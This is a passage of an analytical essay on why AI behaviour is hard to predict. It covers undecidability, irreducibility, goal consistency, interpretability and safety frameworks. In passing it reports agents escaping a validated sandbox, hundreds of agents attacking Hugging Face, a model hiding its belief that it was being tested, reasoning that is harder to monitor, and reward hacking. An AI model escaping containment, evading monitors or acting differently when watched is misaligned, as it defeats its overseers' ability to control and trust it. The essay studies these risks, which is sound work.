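The July tests were not the limited, monitored use that OpenAI recommends, because its reasoning monitors were not running. But a developer can also be wrong about whether its limits will hold, as OpenAI was when the agents escaped from a sandbox it had tested and validated.

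## Limits in principle on predicting an intelligent agent

OpenAI and Anthropic could have foreseen more of their agents' behaviour with better tests and closer monitoring. But some researchers argue that part of an advanced AI system's behaviour will stay unpredictable no matter how good the tests become. Their arguments draw on the nature of intelligence, the theory of computation and the logic of cause and effect. Most are sound, but they prove less than the researchers sometimes claim.

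### Predicting a better player

An author can't work out what a much more intelligent character would do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a character with superhuman intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from the online encyclopaedia Arbital, quotes his account of the rejection letter: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

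Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this idea into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
4. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

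IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all of its moves.

The proof assumes that the predictor works unaided and predicts every decision correctly. A novice can predict some of Deep Blue's moves, for example when it has only one legal reply. An engineer who isn't a chess champion can find any of Deep Blue's moves by running a second copy of it. The argument also fails for a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

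An AI could be unpredictable and still completely safe, because all the moves that nobody can predict might be harmless. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible therefore doesn't follow. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice who can't imagine what moves a chess program will make still knows that it won't knock the board over. Deep Blue could surprise people only with legal chess moves. An AI agent connected to the internet has many more options, and in July 2026 agents went outside the limits set for them by leaving OpenAI's sandbox.

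### Predicting the result from the goal

The result of a game can be easier to predict than the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player trying to guess the next move would make the same guess for either of them. The weak player can still predict that Kasparov will win, because Kasparov is trying to win and is better at it.

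In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. To do so, the visitor has to know that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. The same kind of prediction works for systems that aren't intelligent. As one commenter on the essay noted, someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on.

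*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to show why predicting a player's moves is different from predicting the result of the game. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move that the chess program Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator can't tell which is more likely, each gets 5%. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator therefore assigns the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

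If Deep Blue makes a surprising move that looks bad, the move probably has a strength that a spectator missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably just bad.

Some predictions don't require knowing the agent's goal. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Nielsen's point that the laws of physics exclude some outcomes whatever a future AI tries to do. Some means, such as energy and access to computers, are also useful for almost any goal, so an observer can expect a capable agent to seek them without knowing what it will use them for. As with the warnings that preceded the incidents of 2026, the observer can predict the kind of behaviour but not its date or form.

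For AI safety, the main weakness of goal-based prediction is that it does not cover how the agent will reach its goal. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can correctly predict that they will arrive without knowing whether the friend will speed or hit a cyclist. Yampolskiy notes that there are many ways to reach any goal and that most of them are unsafe. The forecaster can also be wrong about the goal, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

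Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, extends the claim from decisions to capabilities, arguing that nobody can reliably foresee some of an advanced system's abilities before they appear. The chess argument gives this claim little support, because a person can predict that a model will be able to write a working program without being able to write it themselves. Yampolskiy also grants that scaling laws predict general trends and that forecasting some specific capabilities may be possible. Experiments must therefore establish how many abilities developers can forecast, and the results so far are mixed.

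### What no procedure can decide for every program

Another argument comes from the theory of computation. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that there is no general method for answering certain questions about programs. The best-known is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, which is called the halting problem.

No checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would therefore be wrong about that program.

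*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the halting problem to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. For any program T, one can write a second program that runs T in isolation and does something harmful if T stops, and only then. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore also decide whether any program stops, which is the halting problem and is impossible to solve.

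Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. It does apply to safety, because safety is a property of what a program does.

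Alfonseca and colleagues add the premise that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and they conclude that containing one is impossible. But their strict definition of containment requires the control system to block the superintelligence whenever it would do harm and allow it to act in every other case. A cautious control system that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless would not meet this definition, because it would sometimes block something safe, though a regulator might be quite content with it.

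The theorems rule out a procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. Nobody can write a checker that solves the halting problem in general, but any programmer can see that a program which prints "hello" once and has no loops will stop.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply this point to neural networks in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation, so it always stops. If its input is always L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. The question is therefore decidable, but trying every input is seldom practical. A message of just 38 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 3 × 10^91 possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

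Melo and colleagues think developers should build systems that are easy to prove safe, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. One of their designs adds a filter that checks each of the network's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard reply. The system then never produces an output that the filter would reject, whatever the network does. But it is hard to write a filter that catches every harmful output, and for a general assistant this looks like a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

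Agents bring back some of the difficulty. An agent calls the network repeatedly and might never stop. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps, which makes its behaviour decidable again but limits what it can do. Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this loss of usefulness would not prove that safety is impossible.

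Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system is decidable but gives two reasons why this may not help much. The first is that checking such a system can take far too long. Chess, for example, has roughly 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to examine. The second is that a system that rewrites its own code may be safe now but unsafe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some ways of rewriting code, no procedure can determine for every starting program whether the next version will still be safe, and concludes that lasting proofs of safety are available only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

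That conclusion is too strong, because it again treats a limit on predicting all programs as a limit on predicting any one of them. Suppose a program prints a number, adds 1 to that number each time it rewrites itself, and counts as safe if the number isn't 7. If it starts at 8, it will keep changing forever, but a one-line proof shows that it will always be safe. If it starts at 1, it becomes unsafe at its sixth rewrite. The theorem means that no single method can sort every possible starting program into those that will always be safe and those that won't.

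A developer could therefore permit only changes that come with a proof. But nobody has such proofs for frontier models, which are not trained to be easy to analyse.

### Whether running a network is the only way to know

Some processes seem to have no shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to go through every step. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that large neural networks are like this, and draws a severe conclusion. The argument has three premises:

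- The only complete theory of a network is the list of its billions of weights.
- The only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network on the exact input in question.
- A tiny change in the input might completely change the output.

Worden concludes that passing a test shows only that a network passes that test. He gives the example of a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It might get 120 test questions right and the next one wrong, and no one could have predicted the error from the first 120 answers.

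The third premise has some support, since paraphrasing a question can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Anyone who needs a guarantee about every possible input has good reason to worry about this.

But Worden's conclusion is wrong about averages. Suppose a tester picks 3,000 multiplication questions at random from those that users will send, and the table gets them all right. The tester can be 95% confident that the table fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of users' questions. The calculation needs no theory of where the table came from. It doesn't show that the next answer will be right, and it stops applying if users start asking different questions.

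Forecasters have also predicted individual results without running the network. Predictors based on the demand ratings of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did much better than chance, even on types of task they had not been trained on. If passing a test were no evidence of performance on similar tasks, these predictors would have done no better than guessing.

Yampolskiy quotes physics research by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. They found that some irreducible automata become predictable when an observer follows only the large-scale pattern. A misbehaviour rate and a training loss are both large-scale patterns of this sort.

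Worden's first premise is also open to doubt, because a long list of numbers may have a short description. GPT-6 Astra designed the game-playing network as a set of rules, and other models could translate it back into an ordinary program, so that network had a short description. A network with thousands of weights therefore isn't necessarily irreducible, but this example doesn't show that anyone could find a short description of a trained frontier model.

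Irreducibility is the biggest problem when predicting a single important decision by an agent. Knowing the agent's average behaviour helps little in that case, and running the agent beforehand gives the right answer only if the trial reproduces everything the agent will encounter.

### What behaviour in one setting leaves open

Even unlimited observation of an agent in one setting may not reveal what it will do in another. Researchers at Google DeepMind worked out how much it can reveal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start from three assumptions about the agent:

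- **A world model.** The agent acts as if it had consistent beliefs about what causes what.
- **Competence.** In the familiar setting, its beliefs about the effects of each choice are accurate.
- **Optimality.** It always makes the choice that it expects to serve its goal best.

The observer sees the agent's choices and their results, including how well each result serves the goal, but can't see the agent's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one choice, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the dangerous choice is the one ruled out.

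Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which can be at level 0 or 1. The system knows from experience how patients do on each treatment. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. The question is which treatment it will choose for them.

Suppose patients come in five equally common kinds that nobody can tell apart. The table shows which kinds do well in the familiar setting, and what two possible internal models, A and B, predict once the second drug has fixed blood pressure.

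| Kind of patient | Usual level | Familiar setting: treatment 0 | Familiar setting: treatment 1 | Model A, level fixed: treatment 0 | Model A, level fixed: treatment 1 | Model B, level fixed: treatment 0 | Model B, level fixed: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
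| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share who do well | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the familiar setting, the two models make all the same predictions, and a system with either one chooses treatment 1. Once the drug fixes blood pressure, a system with model A expects 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it still chooses treatment 1. A system with model B expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0. An observer who has watched the system treat a million ordinary patients can't tell which model it has.

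The models can differ because patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5 never had blood pressure at level 1 in the familiar setting. These kinds make up 60% of patients, and the data contain nothing about how they would do at that level. Kinds 1 and 4 were always at level 1, so both models must give the same results for them.

This also explains when an observer can rule out a choice. Treatment 1 works for both kinds 1 and 4, so its share of successes is at least 0.4, and would be 1.0 if it also worked for everyone else. Treatment 0 works only for kind 4 among the known patients, so its share lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The two ranges overlap, and the observer can rule out neither treatment.

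An observer can rule out a choice only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other choice. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1. Of all patients, 80% were at level 1 and did well on treatment 1, while 30% were at level 1 and did well on treatment 0. Under the new drug, treatment 1 would then succeed at least 80% of the time, and treatment 0 at most 40%, even if it worked for all of the remaining 10%, whose results are unknown. The observer could therefore rule out treatment 0. Because there are only two options, the system would also be strongly predictable.

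The observer also has to know what has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about blood pressure is different, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour. Information about the new setting can narrow the possibilities, but not always enough to predict the choice. In their example, 90% of a group of older patients have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40% of the original group, and an observer who knows this still can't rule out either treatment.

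Relaxing these generous assumptions makes prediction harder. In the original example, the system could expect treatment 1 to do anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0. If its beliefs about the familiar setting may be slightly wrong, the range widens to between 0.55 worse and 0.88 better. If it pursues a different goal from the one the observer can measure, the range depends on what the observer knows about how the two goals are related. If results that are good by the observer's measure are also good by the system's goal at least 90% of the time, the range is at most from 0.64 worse to 0.82 better. If the observer knows nothing about how the goals are related, any difference is possible. This last case is the most worrying for AI, because developers are often unsure which goal a model has learned in training. For example, the video-game program that had learned to go right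 rather than to go to the coin behaved perfectly until the researchers moved the coin.

In another respect, the result is too pessimistic. It allows for every internal model that fits the data, however strange, but a forecaster can reasonably think that some are more likely than others. The forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that a system won't choose treatment 0 without being able to prove it.

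Bellot and colleagues also show that watching a system in several different settings narrows the range. In the medical example, a trial on patients who take both drugs would answer the question directly. This is a reason for developers to test a model in many kinds of situation rather than run more tests of the same kind. An observer who could read the model's beliefs from its internal workings would not have to infer them from behaviour.

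### Whether models have stable goals

Goal-based prediction works for Kasparov because he tries to win every game. If an AI model's aims changed from one attempt to the next, knowing its aim on Monday would not help on Tuesday. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' failures are, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

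Bias is how far the average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. For example, suppose two robots have to stop on a line. One always stops 3 cm to the right of it, and the other stops 3 cm to the right half the time and 3 cm to the left the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9 cm², which is all bias for the first robot and all variance for the second. Only the first robot looks as if it were aiming at a particular wrong line.

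Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first robot scores 0 and the second scores 1. They generally gave each model each task at least 30 times. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks ranged from exam questions to fixing software bugs.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder tasks need more steps, but the pattern also held within a single task. A model's longer attempts at a question were much more incoherent than its shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

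Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

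Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, predicting a model's behaviour from its goals will often fail for long tasks, because the model will sometimes do things that serve no goal. Averaging many answers to the same question reduces the variance, but an agent usually can't take the same action many times and average the results.

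However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that training had rewarded the models for roughly what the developers intended. Where training has rewarded something much different, they worry that more capable models will make mostly consistent errors, such as reward hacking, because bias from a badly chosen reward doesn't shrink as a model gets better at earning that reward.

The incidents of 2026 look more like bias than variance, because random error doesn't produce sustained effort in one direction. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting past its sandbox to publish a result, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. But these cases are not a fair sample, because a directed failure can end in a break-in that makes the news, and an agent that wanders off and achieves nothing looks like an ordinary fault.

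Current models therefore seem able to hold an aim for long enough to make goal-based prediction useful, at least sometimes, but developers often don't know what the aim is. Repeating a task many times can help. If a model fails in the same way on nearly every run, a developer can expect that failure to recur under the same conditions, even without knowing why it happens. If each run fails differently, the developer can estimate how often the model will fail but not what it will do. In a new setting, as in the example of the two treatments, even a perfectly consistent record may not be enough to predict the model's next choice.

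## Whether understanding of AI keeps pace with its capabilities

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Those workings might show what the model will do in a new setting when its past behaviour doesn't. Many researchers think the field is falling behind the models it studies, although some recent methods have made its prospects look better.

### How to measure the gap

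The most direct measure of understanding is how often researchers correctly predict what a new model will do. Other possible measures are the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain and the time they take to explain a newly discovered behaviour. On any of these measures, understanding keeps pace if researchers do at least as well with each new generation of models as with the last.

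The share of a model's behaviours that researchers can explain may grow from one model to the next while the number they cannot explain also grows. Suppose researchers can explain 10 of the 100 things one model does and 80 of the 400 things its successor does. The share they can explain has doubled to 20%, but the number of unexplained behaviours has grown from 90 to 320.

Researchers have explained some behaviours fairly quickly. Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and by 2026 other teams had linked it to internal features that they could strengthen or weaken. But such explanations come after the behaviour has appeared, and developers deciding whether to train or release a model most need to predict its behaviour beforehand.

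### The case that understanding lags

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the best-known version of the argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that developers choose the conditions of training but nobody designs the resulting mechanisms, so nobody can explain in detail why a model makes a particular choice. Watching a model's behaviour is a poor way to detect deception, since a deceptive model would behave like an honest one. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, but that a reliable way to scan a model for problems would take 5 to 10 years to develop.

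Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. He believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the team had found at most about 3% of those in the medium-sized model.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but had not achieved this by December 2026. That month, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that could help with safety within 18 months. The team does not yet consider its tools for reading internal activity reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic could still meet its goal if "by 2027" means by the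 end of that year, and it is too early to judge Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recommends working on "empirically testable proxy tasks". Two leading teams have now moved away from trying to explain everything, which is good evidence that full understanding lags behind capabilities. It is weaker evidence that prediction lags too, since partial understanding of a model may be enough for a useful warning.

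Developers read models' written reasoning to see what they are planning, but this older source of understanding seems to be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These comparisons are probably the clearest evidence that understanding is lagging behind capabilities, because they apply one kind of monitoring to successive models.

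Even when interpretability tools exist, investigators may not use them. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report did not contain them either. METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not question the research model that did most of the damage. As far as the reports show, nobody examined its internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team did help investigate the incidents involving Claude, though again only after they had happened.

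*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Without such tools, researchers can't quantify the gap between what models do and what people understand about them.

### Predicting without a mechanism

People don't always need to understand how something works to predict what it will do, although Amodei argues that because developers don't understand models' mechanisms, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour they did not intend. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Engineers calculate the pressure lost in a pipe from charts of past measurements, although nobody has a complete theory of turbulence. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss very accurately without knowing how the network would produce its answers, and its deployment simulations usually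 predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

People can understand a system's principles and still be unable to predict its behaviour. Amodei lists snowflakes and cellular automata among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. People who only partly understand a mechanism can also miss a danger. Vane discovered part of how aspirin works about a decade before statistical studies linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness in children.

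Past results are least reliable as a guide when conditions change. According to Nguyen, the regularities of deep learning seldom hold far from where researchers found them, whereas gravity explains both falling objects on Earth and the orbit of the Moon. In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, reading the system's internal model would have helped an observer predict its choice for patients on a second drug, but more data on ordinary patients would not have.

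The lag therefore does little harm to a forecast of how often next month's users will see a common fault, but much more to a forecast of whether a model with new abilities will deceive someone in a situation that no earlier model has faced. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that Apollo is changing its work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, partly because tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo now gives priority to studying how trends in training shape behaviour.

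### Translating internal activity into text

A model's activations are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic for turning them into sentences:

1. Record the model's activation at one point in a text.
2. Have a copy of the model describe that activation in words.
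3. Give only the description to another copy, which tries to rebuild the original numbers.
4. Use reinforcement learning to reward both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains why the third step is needed. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark the description right or wrong. But if another model can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain much of the same information.

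Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain the information needed to rebuild the activation without being true. Suppose the first copy writes "planning to lie about boats" whenever a text concerns boats. The second copy can learn that this phrase means boats and rebuild the activation well, even though the model was not planning any lie. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks each claim in a description separately instead of relying on how well the whole description rebuilds the activation.

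Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, warn that verbal descriptions of a model's activations can be incomplete or invented. Their method reconstructs the text that produced an activation, which a person can inspect, and then has a separate model answer questions about that text. It recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the detail than the best earlier method.

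The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, converts a layer's activations into words without needing a model to write explanations. Researchers calculate how small changes in those activations affect what comes later, and average the results over many positions in many texts. The average gives them a fixed way to do the conversion. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good readout would include "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into groups and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readouts.

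The translation method's main practical success so far came in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers supported this finding with other methods. This meant that the model's good behaviour in the tests might not continue after release, but Anthropic could not tell from the finding what the model would do instead.

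According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models. A monitor that detects a plan before the model acts on it predicts behaviour only a short time ahead. That may be enough to stop an agent from attacking a website, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to train the agent.

### What single neurons do

For years most researchers believed that a typical neuron, one of a network's simple processing units, mixes several unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this extra step was mostly unnecessary. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats and cars. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that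 both share.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves seem to have one main job and another 7% two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, by its most generous measure. The rise reflects newer models and better tools, and Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a separate Anthropic paper from November 2026, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

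A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and write a short description of each. They gave each description to another model as a judge and tested it in three ways:

- **Firing.** The judge predicted whether the neuron would respond to a given passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
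- **Simulation.** The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and put the judge's guesses in place of its activity. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- **New text.** The judge wrote passages that made neurons respond more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive because it is a successful prediction outside the range of the data. However, it concerns neurons rather than the behaviour of the whole model.

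Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But the discarded activity may still matter for some abilities. The scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives Gopher a loss about 3% higher than Chinchilla's, and the two models scored more than 7 points apart on exam questions. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ.

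It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The larger model is simpler when measured by share, but a researcher has far more active neurons to follow.

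Other researchers doubt that the neuron results change much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because they measure different things. Someone could know what nearly every neuron in a model does and still not know why the model produced a particular output.

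Predicting a model's decision requires knowing how its parts affect one another. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether adjusting the feature will change the model's behaviour. They present this result as preliminary, but it is the right kind of evidence because it uses a model's structure to forecast the effect of a change.

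### Watching mechanisms form

Researchers in developmental interpretability study a model during training instead of waiting until it is finished. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how they save copies of the model at intervals, look for a particular mechanism in each copy, and check whether the mechanism and the related ability appear together.

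Researchers can use activation patching to find out whether a part of a model causes an answer. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one part's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part helps carry the information about location.

The best-known finding concerns induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has already seen. After reading "Marie Curie" once, such a model predicts "Curie" the next time it reads "Marie". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and found that every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as these heads formed. Learning from earlier text lowered the loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 after it. A reduction of 0.4 multiplies the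 typical probability of the correct next token by about 1.5.

Someone training another model of the same kind could reasonably use this finding to predict the same change at about the same point. But the finding covers a mechanism that researchers have already identified and that forms very early in training. Five billion tokens is less than 0.4% of the text used to train Chinchilla.

Kendiukhov hopes that developers will be able to spot the precursors of unsafe behaviour during training and intervene before it develops, but this is still a proposal. Warning signs in the training of the model behind the Hugging Face attack suggest that such precursors may exist, but OpenAI found them only in retrospect, when it already knew what to look for.

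### AI systems that audit other models

In an auditing exercise, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it. Amodei describes an early version at Anthropic in which several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. AI agents can now act as the investigators. In an automated test of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better when they could read translations of the model's activations, and could succeed even without its training data. This could matter to outside auditors, who seldom see training data, although they would still need access to the activations.

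An auditor who finds a hidden flaw has predicted how the model will behave in situations where the flaw matters. Finding a flaw is easier in the exercises than in practice, because there is always one to find. A developer checking an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has a flaw, and GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of the effects of training data were much worse under that kind of uncertainty.

AI has also sped up the search for ways round safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a safeguard) at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. The safeguards cover chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal with an automated system on October 6, almost three months early, though it had expressed only moderate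 confidence beforehand. The system finds weaknesses before attackers do, but finding them doesn't explain why they exist or show which ones the next safeguard will have.

### Whether AI speeds up understanding as much as capability

If AI speeds up both capability research and research on understanding AI equally, the gap between capabilities and understanding need not widen. METR roughly estimated that capability progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. For understanding, the evidence consists of examples, such as the automated jailbreak search and the agents that describe neurons, which show that AI helps but not how much.

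Capability research may gain more from AI agents than interpretability research does. Agents do best when a program can check their work, and much capability research can be checked by measuring test scores or loss. Some interpretability work can also be checked automatically. For example, an agent can test thousands of neuron descriptions against the neurons' activity. But no automatic check can yet establish whether a description of a model's motives is true, and training a system to reconstruct activations mainly improves its ability to do that. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

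Faster capability research also leaves less time to check each new tool. Suppose it takes six months to establish that a monitor works on a given model. If a new generation of models arrives every six months, the monitor is one generation behind by the time it has been checked. If one arrives every three months, the monitor is two generations behind, and the developer has to hope that it still works on the newest model.

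## How developers decide when they cannot predict

Because nobody can foresee everything a new model will do, the leading companies use safety frameworks to decide whether to train and release it. These are published rules that tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities a model reaches. They are meant to rely on tests instead of forecasts. A developer doesn't need to predict when a model will be able to help make a biological weapon, as long as tests detect that ability in time. But the frameworks still depend on some foresight, and developers have had to find other responses when it failed.

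### How a safety framework works

A typical framework has four steps:

1. Name a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
2. Set a threshold, the level of that capability at which ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough.
3. Test models for the capability at intervals.
4. Add stronger safeguards before a model crosses the threshold, or stop until they are ready.

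OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the first of its two thresholds, "High", needs stronger safeguards before release, and one that reaches the second, "Critical", needs them during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches them.

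Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, shows how a safety margin can work. Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that barely passed one test would therefore be tested again after a fourfold increase, still within the sixfold margin.

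Not every framework covers all these steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 developers with a policy for updating their framework, 9 with rules on how often to test, 8 with conditions for halting development, and 7 with rules on elicitation.

### Where the frameworks need foresight

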